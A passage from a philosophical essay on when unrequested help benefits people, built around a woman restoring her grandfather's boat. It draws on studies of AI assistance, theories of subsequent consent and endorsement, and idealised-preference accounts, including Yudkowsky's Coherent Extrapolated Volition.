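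*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) compared people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT users reported the weakest sense of ownership, and most of them couldn't accurately quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The sample was small, with 18 people in each group, and the researchers released the work before peer review. The participants also had no strong desire to write these essays, so feeling less ownership of them probably mattered less than it would for a goal they cared about.

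Both experiments bear more on whether people recognise that a result isn't wholly their own than on whether this makes them worse off. People seem to recognise it fairly well. To judge whether they are worse off, a hedonist would ask whether they minded, and a preference theorist would ask whether they had wanted to write the text themselves.

The most troubling result for defenders of help is that it can leave people less motivated on the next task they do alone. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues ran four online experiments in which 3,562 participants did office tasks such as drafting emails and generating ideas. People who worked with an AI produced better work, but they did no better when they moved on to another task alone. They felt more in control again, but were less motivated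 and more bored than people who had worked alone throughout.

This matters for the freed-time argument, which assumed that Mara would enjoy 400 evenings on a second boat as much as she would have enjoyed them on the one the crew finished. Suppose that, after seeing how fast the crew works, she finds each evening worth 2 points instead of 3. In the earlier hedonist calculation, she would then have 800 points for her evenings, 150 for pride and 300 for the extra sailing. That makes 1,250, which is less than the 1,350 she would have had without help. The experiments do suggest that help with one project can make the next one less enjoyable, but they give no reason to expect a drop of that size, or one lasting two years. They measured feelings within a single session, about tasks the researchers had chosen.

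There is less evidence about satisfaction in real jobs than there once seemed to be. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that 82 per cent of scientists at a large company became less satisfied with their work after it introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. Newspapers widely repeated the figure, but it is not reliable evidence. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

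Help can also keep people from learning a skill they would otherwise have gained. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task using a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. The assisted group was not significantly faster, and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Some assisted developers still learned well, and they tended to be the ones who asked the assistant to explain things or checked that they understood its code. Others handed over the whole task, and some of those finished quickly but learned very little.

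## Approval given before the help and approval given after it

A developer may be eager to use an AI assistant in the morning and regret it in the evening, when he finds he has learned nothing. Mara's opinion of help could also depend on when she is asked. She might ask for the crew in March and regret it by June. Or she might refuse it in March and be grateful by June that the benefactor sent it anyway.

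If she asked for the crew and understood what she was asking for, the benefactor bears little blame, because he only carried out her decision. Her regret is some evidence that the help was bad for her, but it doesn't cancel the permission she gave.

If she refused the help, her later gratitude could have several explanations. She may have misjudged the crew in March, for example by expecting them to use plywood. She may want different things now. Or she may be making the best of a restoration that nobody can undo. Even if the help did her good, the benefactor overrode a decision that was hers to make. To excuse him, her approval would have to work like permission, not merely show that he had guessed well.

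### Consent after the fact

Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will one day see they were right. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, used actual consent as the basis for a general account of when paternalism is justified. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the central part of her complex condition. The person may consent before or after the interference, or may merely be disposed to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information. By that standard, Mara might count as consenting to the secret helper's work on her plank even if she never hears about it, as long as she wouldn't mind if she did.

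Van De Veer found it mysterious how Mara, by consenting in June, could give up a right she still had in March. Chwang (2009) replies in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that later consent is no stranger than consent in advance. He thinks both rest on the same attitude, not minding, by which a person gives up her claim to complain or demand compensation. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to see it cited, but he didn't mind, and he told the student so.

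Consent in this sense is different from gratitude. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws Chwang's bag into a river when neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. Chwang can be glad that the bag went into the river and still ask the prankster to pay for his soaked belongings. Likewise, Mara may love the boat in June and still want an apology, in which case she is grateful but hasn't consented. Or she may wish the benefactor had never sent the crew but decide to let the matter drop, which Chwang would count as consent.

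A practical worry is that the benefactor acts in March on approval he won't get until June, and Mara might die in May. Chwang answers that her death counts against the benefactor only if we judge people by how things turn out rather than by what they could reasonably expect. If we do judge by how things turn out, consent in advance has the same weakness, since someone could trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on Mill's unsafe bridge, takes a view on which later approval isn't needed. If the man we hold back condemns us afterwards, it is wrong to go on interfering, but it wasn't wrong to hold him back, provided we didn't know he would object.

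The most serious objection concerns sex. A man who forces sex on a woman who refuses him, expecting her to approve later, has raped her even if she does. Chwang replies that refusals have special weight in sexual matters. He points out that a woman's consent yesterday doesn't permit sex if she refuses today, yet nobody concludes that advance consent is always worthless.

The point about advance consent is fair, but the rule about refusal may not be special to sex. In most matters that are a person's own, a clear refusal at the time seems to outweigh predicted approval. Mara's boat matters less than her body, so it may take less to outweigh her refusal, but the benefactor still knew she had refused. Chwang also discusses Feinberg's proposal that when people change their minds, we should go by their most voluntary decision and perhaps, in a tie, by the earlier one. In March Mara was calm, sober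 and well informed. If she is no more so in June, her refusal stands. Her later consent can settle the matter between them, as forgiveness does, but it can't have given him permission in March.

### When the help produces the approval

Her June approval might still be good evidence that the crew benefited her. But the crew's work may have caused her to approve, whether or not it benefited her.

Chwang considers the extreme version, in which a scientist brainwashes people into consenting to whatever he has done to them. Chwang thinks their consent is worthless because it bypasses their reasoning, and he would say the same if the scientist had brainwashed them into agreeing beforehand. He thinks ordinary upbringing is surely acceptable, even though parents restrict their children and also instil the values by which the children later approve of the restrictions. He finds it hard to say exactly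 what separates upbringing from brainwashing, and leaves that to others.

Nobody has tampered with Mara's reasoning, but it is hard to be sorry about the help when the boat is afloat and her father is laughing on deck. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that, before we ask her, we think the crew is equally likely to have made her life better or worse, and that 90 per cent of the people who benefit from such help are grateful for it. If only 30 per cent of the people it harms are also grateful, Mara's gratitude raises the chance that she benefited to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If 80 per cent of those it harms are grateful, the chance rises only to 53 per cent. We would then learn more from a complaint than from her thanks, because a complaint would lower the chance from 50 to 33 per cent.

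The benefactor can't solve this problem by citing thanks from other people whose boats he has finished. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, considers the same worry about asking mothers whether to have a child. They may base their answers on being glad that their own children exist, and they would be glad of that whether or not having a child was the better choice.

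### "I'll be glad I did it"

Still, people often decide what to do by imagining how they will feel about it afterwards, and this usually works. Harman (2009) starts *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with an evening when she was choosing between working on the paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should.

A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. If she has the child, she will love him and never wish she had waited. Harman thinks this is bad reasoning, although the girl's prediction is correct and her later attitude will be reasonable.

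Harman attributes the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to be any worse placed then to know or to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may be true of beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes. The mother is glad because she loves her particular son, which is a reason the girl doesn't have yet.

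One objection is that the girl would also be glad if she waited, just as Parfit's reader of *King Lear* would have had no regrets about the party. Harman agrees that something has gone wrong, because the same reasoning supports both choices, but the objection doesn't explain what. It might even suggest that the girl can't go wrong, which Harman denies. Asking which choice would leave her gladder wouldn't help either. Harman describes a woman with four children who is only just coping, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off if she had a fifth. She would be intensely glad of the fifth child and only mildly glad to have been prudent, but she still shouldn't have it.

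Similarly, a boat that the benefactor's crew finishes overnight makes a better story than two more winters of planking, so Mara may be more vividly grateful for it even if working through those winters would have been better for her.

Not everything she is glad about in June is suspect. Suppose her father dies after the second summer, having sailed with her in both. She will always be glad of those afternoons, and because she already loved him in March, she could have given them their full weight when she made her decision. But she may also have grown fond of this particular boat, including the initials that one of the crew carved inside a locker. She didn't have that fondness in March, and she would have grown just as fond of the boat she was building herself. On Harman's account, it is reasonable for her to prefer the boat she has, but that preference gave her no reason in March to want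 the crew's help.

Harman still wants us to imagine how we will feel, because later gladness is usually a sign that a choice was a good one, even though it isn't what makes it good. It stops being a sign if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone, or if the person can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. Harman imagines joining the army reserves herself. She likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness. The reserves would make her tough and respectful, and by her new standards she would be glad of the change. If ten years of finished boats turn Mara into someone who can't imagine why anybody would spend a winter planing oak, her thanks to the benefactor, like the reservist's gladness, won't be a sign that the help was good.

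### Endorsement and the challenge model

Ronald Dworkin thought a person's approval was more than evidence that something had improved her life. He claimed that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it, a view known as the endorsement constraint. One of his examples is a misanthrope whom other people love but who thinks their love is worthless. Dworkin thought their love doesn't make the misanthrope's life much better. If Dworkin is right, the benefactor can't improve Mara's life by something she keeps rejecting, however sound the boat is.

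Dworkin connected this with a general view of the good life. On what he called the model of impact, a life is good because of the difference it makes to the rest of the world. He preferred the model of challenge, on which living well is more like a skilful performance. A person responds well or badly to her particular circumstances, and a good response has value even if it has no lasting effect. Her endorsement is needed because the response has to be her own, made because she thinks it is the right one.

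If impact is what counts, the boat is restored with or without the crew, but two years sooner with them. On the challenge model, which values performance, the crew has performed in Mara's place. Money for timber would only change the circumstances she responds to, as a legacy or a mild winter would. Dworkin considers endorsement necessary but not sufficient, so Mara can approve of the crew wholeheartedly in June without turning their work into her performance. But asking for the crew could itself be a good response if her father is dying and she decides that two summers with him matter more than working on the boat.

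Dworkin ruled out approval gained by hypnosis, brainwashing or fear, and was suspicious of any method that makes a person less able to judge what she has been given. He allowed some room for approval that comes later. A child whose parents make him practise music may come to agree that it improved his life, and if he doesn't, he has lost little.

Wilkinson (2003) argues in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* that, for some important mistakes people make about their lives, the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. Suppose Mara's father was a doctor who became convinced in old age that nothing he did for his patients was worth doing. The constraint implies that his work made his life no better, which is hard to believe. A defender could say that the constraint doesn't apply to such a plain mistake, but then a paternalist can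 say that Mara's refusal was a plain mistake too.

Wilkinson also argues that the constraint gives no sensible answer when people change their minds. If Mara rejects the crew's work in March, endorses it in June and rejects it again at sixty, we have to decide which opinion determines whether the crew improved her life. If we use her last opinion, the value of everything before it depends on her final mood, and if we use the one she held longest, the answer depends on when she happened to die.

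His remaining criticism is that Dworkin's main argument, which appeals to integrity, doesn't support his opposition to paternalism. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) finds that the argument works only against less sophisticated kinds of paternalism, because it concentrates on profound convictions, and many convictions are fairly unreflective. Mara may never have asked herself why she wants to fit every plank. If so, the crew was still working on her boat, but it harmed her integrity less than it would have harmed that of a woman who had built her life around fitting every plank.

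Dworkin considered and rejected a weaker claim, that endorsement adds to the value of what a person has but isn't necessary for it. This claim avoids the problem raised by the doctor's case. It also fits what most people would say about Mara in June, that the boat does her more good now that she has stopped resenting it.

### Changing what a person wants

If approval makes help better, a powerful enough benefactor can also improve his results by changing Mara until she approves. The hedonist had trouble objecting to this. A preference theorist has to decide whether to judge the outcome by what Mara wants now or by what she would want afterwards.

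Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* illustrates the difficulty with Paul, who loves art. Paul rates possible lives, including the preferences he would have in them, from 0 to 1. He rates life as a struggling artist who loves art at 0.8, and life as a successful banker who loves banking at only 0.3. But if he went to business school and his preferences changed, he would rate the successful banker's life at 1. Using his later rating ignores his present interest in shaping who he becomes, while using his present rating ignores what he would actually think of his own life. Voorhoeve concludes that any measure based on satisfying preferences will have serious drawbacks, and suggests using a list of goods that people with many different values can recognise.

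Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, develops a distinction that the philosopher Brian Barry drew in 1989. On a "proactive" view, giving someone a new desire and satisfying it benefits her. On a "reactive" view, only satisfying the desires she already has can benefit her. The proactive view explains why introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love is good for her. But it also implies that you could do a woman a favour by painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her want it to be red. This seems backwards, since the world is supposed to fit our desires.

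The reactive view is hard to state. Dietz imagines that someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. We may deny that the hypnosis benefits her, but once she wants the book, getting it seems to benefit her. A bystander who knew the hypnotist was coming could also benefit her by ordering the book in advance. So we can't simply ignore desires that have the wrong sort of cause, because that would imply that the book does her no good. We could say instead that frustrated desires are bad for people and satisfied ones are merely not bad, but that implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born.

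Dietz's most promising version lets the answer depend on who is asking. The new desire counts for the bystander, who can't prevent it, but not for the hypnotist while he is deciding whether to create it. The problem is that there would no longer be a single fact about how well the woman's life goes. Dietz mentions that Dale Dorsey (2019) applied the restriction to reasons for action instead of welfare. On that kind of theory, the benefactor could grant that Mara would be satisfied if her wants were engineered, but he would have to accept that this gives him no reason to engineer them. This is an attractive way to treat the benefactor's choice, although Dietz doubts that it avoids the problems.

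The examples so far mostly add a desire, but *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay posted to an online forum, discusses a pill that also removes some. It adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagined himself married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would make him give all this up and spend his days happily and obsessively reading about science. He would have no false beliefs, he would never want to go back, and over his lifetime he would be better off by every measure of satisfaction.

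The essay argues that if Arneson prefers not to take the pill, which would give him new wants, taking it could be worse for him. If he refuses it, those wants never exist, so he isn't neglecting them. A young man who refuses to save for his old age is different, because he will want money at seventy whatever he does now. Arneson himself was more neutral, and wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

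The pill is so disturbing because it destroys things Arneson cares about against his will. Piano lessons don't make a child abandon anyone, though she may hate the piano at first and come to love it only because her parents didn't let her stop. A new hobby likewise leaves a friend's old attachments in place. Without this difference, the essay's argument could also count against the lessons. The essay considers and rejects a compromise on which the pill could be better for Arneson if the gain were large enough. That compromise seems harder to dismiss if he is miserable to begin with.

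If the benefactor gave Mara such a pill, so that she lost interest in joinery and wanted only to lie on deck, she would thank him sincerely every June. Her thanks wouldn't count in his favour, because she would have thanked him whatever he had made her want.

### When later approval carries weight

The crew either comes or doesn't, so the benefactor will hear only one of Mara's two possible verdicts and needs to estimate the other.

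| If the crew comes | If it stays away | What the two together suggest |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad it came | She is sorry it didn't | Good evidence for sending it |
| She is glad it came | She is glad it didn't | Very little |
| She is sorry it came | She is glad it didn't | Good evidence against sending it |
| She is sorry it came | She is sorry it didn't | Very little, except that she is hard to please |

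None of Harman's examples counts against acting on the first combination, though she leaves open whether a reasonable aversion could make someone regret even the best choice. From what we know of Mara, she belongs in the second row. She would have been proud of a boat she finished herself, so her gratitude for the crew is weak evidence in favour of helping her. The benefactor could learn a little more by watching her with a neighbour who is still working on his own hull. Pity for him would support helping her, but repeatedly finding reasons to pick up his hand plane would not.

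Mara also has to know what she is approving of. Thanking the merchant for his low prices doesn't mean she approves of the benefactor paying him. The benefactor would have to tell her about the money, the bolt and the plank, and she would need time to think about how they affect her belief that she restored the boat alone. If she then laughs and says she would have done the same for him, her approval counts for a lot. Being sure she would react this way doesn't entitle him to claim her approval in advance, especially if he has deliberately avoided finding out.

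Mara should judge the help by standards that it didn't give her. She can still learn from it. If she discovers in June that she cares more about sailing than she thought, she has learned something about herself that she can explain in terms that would have made sense to her in March. She couldn't do that if she had taken the pill. It also matters whether she feels free to complain, because a person who has been given a boat may think it rude to wish she hadn't received it.

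Approval can pass all these tests when the benefactor had no way of asking, as when Mara was eighty and unconscious in hospital. With one good summer left, she would probably have been sorry to wake and find the boat still in pieces. He can tell her exactly what he did and why he didn't wait. If she is glad, and would have been just as free to be angry, he has the best evidence he could get that he was right to send the crew. Now that she can answer, he would still be wise to ask her before he does anything to the trailer.

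## What idealised preferences would say about help

When the benefactor can't ask Mara, or thinks her answer would be based on a mistake, he can try to work out what she would want if she were better informed. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be unhappy together. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something they would love, such as pineapple, if they have never tried it.

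Mara might drop her refusal of the crew if she knew more, as the woman would drop her wish to marry, or she might keep it whatever she learned. Philosophers have proposed several ways to find out which, and not all of them treat a wish to do something oneself in the same way.

### Three ways to correct a preference

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed exposing a person's desires to facts and logic by having her bring all the relevant available information to mind, vividly and repeatedly, with nobody pressing their own values on her. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. He expected some desires to fade, including those formed by generalising from an unusual case and those exaggerated because the person went without something as a child.

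If Mara distrusts every boatyard because one ruined her father's dinghy, Brandt's test would require her to consider that dinghy alongside the hundreds of boats that yards repair well. She would also have to imagine working on January evenings with numb fingers, the sailing she would miss, and the moment when a plank fits tightly against the next. If she still wanted to do the work herself, her wish would be rational by that standard.

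We usually trust informed desires because we think they improve on uninformed ones. Loeb (1995) argues that Brandt's method doesn't capture this reason for trusting them. Part of the problem is that the way facts are presented can itself change what a person wants. If Mara watched a close-up film of every splinter she was going to get, each night for a month, she might stop wanting to do joinery without learning anything that counted against it.

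Peter Railton (1986) treated the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what she would want herself to want or pursue if she considered her present situation with full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, who may not be thirsty at all, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids.

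Mara's adviser would know the state of every plank, how long her father had to live, and how the next two years would go with the crew and without it. The adviser would then say what she wanted Mara to pursue. Loeb thinks Railton explains better than Brandt why information improves a desire, but only by weakening the connection between a person's good and what moves her. The adviser might want things for Mara that Mara has no interest in.

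*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a more ambitious correction to people's preferences to propose what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity. In its opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and thinks that giving him box A would not help him. Under the full proposal, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, calls it much too challenging for anyone's first attempt at such an AI.

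We would extrapolate Mara's volition by correcting her beliefs and then giving her more time to think. After another week she might see that she could let the crew repair the trailer and still keep them away from the hull. If she refuses help out of a touchiness that she dislikes in herself, we would imagine her with less of it. We would also imagine her discussing the matter for years with her father and the neighbours, since Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what people would think after growing up alone in a padded cell.

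Knowing what someone wants doesn't settle how to help them. Yudkowsky lists six things he could do for Fred: advise him to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly so that he takes more care next time. All but the last would probably get Fred his diamond, but they leave him with very different amounts to do. If he had wanted to find it by his own cleverness, most of them would spoil that. An extrapolation of Fred's preferences therefore has to cover how he wants to be helped as well as what he wants to end up with.

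### An adviser with nothing left to learn

Mara took up the boat partly to find out how her grandfather had built it and partly to become a good joiner. A fully informed Mara already knows exactly how he built it. If the idealisation also gives her skills, as Yudkowsky's may, she is already a better joiner than the actual Mara will be after two years. So she may not want to spend 400 evenings in the shed.

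The same difficulty affects a student who wants to find a proof, or someone halfway through a detective novel. Both want to overcome a lack of knowledge, and idealisation removes that lack by giving them the answer. The extra information either fulfils their wish or makes it impossible to fulfil, without showing that the wish was a mistake. If we went by what an idealised self wanted for herself, we would have to say that nobody gains anything by learning, and we would always side with the helper who supplies the answer.

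Only part of Mara's project is vulnerable in this way. With complete information and skill, she would have nothing left to find out and no room to improve. But the boat would still need restoring, and she could still want to be the person who restores it, just as someone who has studied every photograph of a mountain can still want to climb it.

Railton's account avoids much of the difficulty, because it asks what the adviser wants for the actual Mara, who doesn't yet know what the adviser knows. A mathematics teacher can know a proof and still want her pupil to discover it. Similarly, the adviser could want Mara to have her 400 evenings, even if the adviser herself would find them dull.

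But the teacher keeps quiet because she still cares about discovery. If knowing everything had left her indifferent to it, she might read out the proof. Mara's adviser could have lost interest in the same way, like a retired champion who can't remember why winning mattered. Then the adviser's only reason to want the evenings for Mara would be that Mara wants them, and the adviser is supposed to correct Mara's present wants. Railton could reply that the adviser has Mara's own motives and will go on caring about discovery unless some fact counts against it. That seems right for an adviser who knows a good deal more than Mara, but it is much harder to say what would interest someone who knew everything.

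Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser also can't reasonably want Mara to have a desire that would be irrational for Mara, so Mara must have a rational way to acquire it. Shemmer concludes that which desires the adviser can want Mara to have depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to her.

This is awkward for projects of discovery. Suppose Mara's grandfather hid a letter behind a frame near the stern. The adviser has an excellent reason to want Mara to dismantle that part of the boat herself, but she can't explain it without revealing the letter. She could say only that the stern is worth taking slowly, and Mara would have to trust her. The actual benefactor might be in the same position if a cousin had told him about the letter.

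### Self-reliance with and without mistakes

In most people, a wish to manage alone is a mixture of beliefs and attachments. The table lists some reasons Mara might have for turning the crew away, and how better information would probably affect each.

| Why she refuses the crew | What she would learn | What probably happens to her wish |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks she would be in the benefactor's debt | He wants nothing in return | It disappears |
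| She thinks the neighbours would laugh at her | All of them had help with their own boats | It disappears |
| She thinks hard work always improves people | It made her last employer unbearable | It weakens |
| Nobody helped her as a child, and she learned not to want help | Where her wish came from | Hard to say |
| She wants to have restored her grandfather's boat | Nothing that counts against it | It stays |

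The first three reasons depend on beliefs that could be false. If the benefactor wants nothing in return, then refusing his help for fear of debt rests on a mistake, like Fred's request for box A, and Mara loses nothing she cares about when the benefactor corrects it. The last reason doesn't depend on such a belief, because she could learn everything about boats, crews and the next two years and still want to have restored this boat herself.

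The fourth reason is harder because it involves no mistake about the boat or the crew. Brandt's method might remove the wish, since he expected the effects of early deprivation to fade when people faced the facts. But an unhappy origin doesn't make a wish mistaken. Many people become doctors because of an illness in the family, and nobody thinks they should give up medicine when they notice the connection. If a doubtful origin were enough to disqualify a wish, Crisp's story about hunter-gatherers would also disqualify everyone's esteem for effort.

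Yudkowsky would ask whether Mara wants to be moved by this wish. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he sincerely believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, although Fred has decided on it.

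Mara might say she is keeping the crew away to honour her grandfather when she really can't stand being grateful to anyone. If she dislikes this about herself, her refusal may not survive extrapolation. But if she recognises her stubbornness, knows where it came from, and is rather fond of it, there is nothing left to correct. Voorhoeve points out that being committed to something usually includes wanting to stay committed to it, as an artist wants to keep and develop her appreciation of art. If Mara also wants to keep her wish for self-reliance, that wish is unlikely to be the result of a mistake.

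Correcting someone's beliefs can also make her want to do something herself when she had wanted help. Another woman might ask for the crew only because she believes she is hopeless with tools. If she knew that she could do the job in two years and would love it, she would want to do it herself. Her request is then no better a guide to her idealised preference than an uninformed refusal. The benefactor could tell her this and offer her a week's lessons. If he turned her down without telling her, he would be acting like the man who refused to lend Mara a shipwright because he thought refusing would be good for her character.

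### Whether one person could know every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. To rank Mara's possible lives, her idealised self must know what each would be like to live. But what some lives are like depends partly on what the person living them has never known. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person's life, which someone who had also experienced hundreds of other ways of living couldn't experience as the Amish do. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's general point that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

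Mara's pride in a well-fitted plank depends partly on the planks she has split. An adviser who remembered fitting every plank in every life open to Mara might take no more pride in it than in tying a shoelace, and so might underrate it for a woman who had fitted eleven. We could try to prevent this by having the adviser live one life at a time, forgetting each before the next and remembering them all only at the end. But each life would have come with its own standards, and a person who suddenly remembered them all might have no settled view about which was best.

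Sobel also suggests that an adviser with such advantages might think the actual person would be better off dead, just as some people think they would be better off dead after severe brain damage. One reader of Arbital's page proposes limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the actual person could gain with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see that person as badly informed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve matters.

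The proposal helps with Mara as well. A Mara who had spent fifty years in boatyards could still remember being bad at joinery, and might well want her younger self to have the pleasure of getting better. Her advice would be worth having, but she would not be fully informed, so she could be wrong about lives she had never looked into.

Rosati's (1995) *Full Information Accounts of the Good* starts from choices between lives that would make us different people. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that an "Ideal Advisor" has to understand a person's possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. Rosati doubts that anyone could do this from a single perspective, because what someone can appreciate depends on what she is like. A patient Mara might see what is good about two winters of planking but miss what is good about a fast passage in a strong wind, and a restless Mara might do the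 reverse.

Rosati also denies that our informed selves have authority over us. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although people also have ideals that conflict with those motives. Mara may be lazy and wish that she weren't. Full information may leave her just as lazy, and her informed self would then recommend the crew. Mara could fairly object that she wanted advice from someone without her laziness.

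Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals also motivate her, so the adviser would have them too. This seems right about Mara, who goes to the shed on wet evenings largely because of the sort of person she wants to be. But someone still has to decide how much the ideal counts against the wish to stay by the fire. If the adviser decides, her decision will depend on how strong the ideal was when we gave Mara full information, and it may have been unusually strong that week.

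### Idealised selves who disagree

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. This had long been Carlsmith's best guess about ethics, but he found it had problems with circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

Idealised preferences can be indeterminate because a person can learn the same facts in different ways and end up with different values. One version of Mara might spend her first extra century at sea and her second in boatyards, while another does the reverse. By the end, both know everything about sailing and joinery, but the first may have come to think of a boat as something to sail, and the second as something to build. The first would then let the crew in and the second would send them away, although neither has made a mistake.

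We could ask the actual Mara which of them to trust, but she might choose badly, perhaps because she hasn't thought much about how people change over a century. We would then want to know what she would choose if she were better informed, which already requires a method of informing her. Yudkowsky accepts something like this circularity. He wants the process to take account of how people would want it to work, and he allows that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each of which would be acceptable by its own standards.

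Yudkowsky has terms for these failures. An extrapolation has "spread" when it yields several possible answers and "muddle" when the answers conflict, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she had one but would complain if she didn't. If Mara would be sorry whether the crew came or stayed away, her extrapolation is muddled. Where spread and muddle are too great, he says, the AI should keep people's options open, rather than guess, until they make up their own minds.

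That is good advice for the benefactor too. If six out of ten idealised versions of Mara would let the crew in and four would refuse, he shouldn't treat the majority as decisive, because the crew's work can't be undone and the hull can wait. The advice is less helpful when waiting also has a permanent effect, as it would if Mara were eighty and lost a summer each time he left her options open.

Arbital's page considers how to help someone whose preferences are circular: he prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Refusing to feed him for that reason would be silly. We could ask which he would choose from all three at once, or explain the circle and see what he then asked for. We could also let him choose his own toppings and mainly make sure that nothing on the pizza is poisonous. If Mara preferred the crew to lessons, lessons to working unaided,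 and working unaided to the crew, the benefactor could likewise let her choose and check that the sternpost was sound.

Carlsmith's remaining problem, passivity, is that a person who always asks what her idealised self would want may be looking for an answer that doesn't exist yet. He accepts that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and that they can give hypothetical versions of themselves as much authority as they choose. But he thinks they can't keep trying forever to approximate the self they would become, and have to create themselves, often here and now. Mara might settle whether she is a builder or a sailor by going out to the shed for another winter. If so, the benefactor can't find the answer in advance, however good his model of her is.

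### Background rules and first aid

Yudkowsky's paper covers two topics that he says he confused when he first wrote it. The first is the procedure the AI should start from, which he calls the initial dynamic. It is meant to find out what humanity wants, which might be something quite different from an AI that extrapolates anyone's volition. The second is the world that might result, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". Most of what he says about help concerns this second topic. He offers these ideas as guesses that programmers should keep out of the initial dynamic, since they could be wrong and might be hard to remove later. If people would want help to work in these ways, a decent initial dynamic should reveal that.

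His main guess is that humanity would choose a small set of universal background rules, and would not want anything to optimise every detail of individual lives. By rules he means regularities like those of nature, not laws that somebody enforces. One current rule, which he would like to reverse, is that people age, grow weaker and die. The rules should be few and clear enough for people to learn in a reasonable time, so that they can predict and manipulate their world.

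An AI that adds $250 to your earnings to bring them up to a target is managing the details of your life. If wood stopped rotting, Mara would also get help, since her sternpost would be sound. But so would everyone else's, and nobody would have looked at her hull and decided what it should become. She could learn the new rule and rely on it as she continued planking.

But a background rule can leave people with as little to do as a crew can. "Anything you want built will appear by morning" is universal, clear and easy to learn. In a world with that rule, Mara could still choose to build by hand, but her work would be as unnecessary as if the benefactor's number were on the wall of every shed. So even help that comes through general rules has to leave some things for people to do, and Yudkowsky's description doesn't specify which.

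He gives some protection against the opposite danger, that a distant future self will have strange enthusiasms. "Distance" is his term for how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to her present self. As distance grows, instructions to do something should lose force much faster than prohibitions. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify preventing them from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

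Carlsmith similarly compares the world that a vastly enlarged version of himself would like best with a world of puppies playing in the grass. The puppies seem a fairly safe choice to him because he can already see their appeal.

For Mara, "let the crew in, for reasons you couldn't follow" is a "do this", and should carry little weight. "Don't launch, because you will regret it" is a "don't", and deserves attention even if the explanation is beyond her. The asymmetry suits a person who wants to run her own projects, since it allows others to warn her much more readily than to finish things for her. (When Yudkowsky revised the paper, he moved this asymmetry to his guesses about the eventual world. He would allow it into the starting procedure only if it didn't make that procedure too hard to improve.)

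Samantha Atkins objected that, whether or not we called such an AI a parent, its solution would still be an alien "gift" from outside humanity to fix what people could not. She asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky replied that he imagined the arrangement as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up, not as a permanent home. He added that people could credit the programmers and their donors with solving the problems. Since they were human and had intended that a lot of things get fixed, he would call it humanity solving its own problems, "on a highly abstract level."

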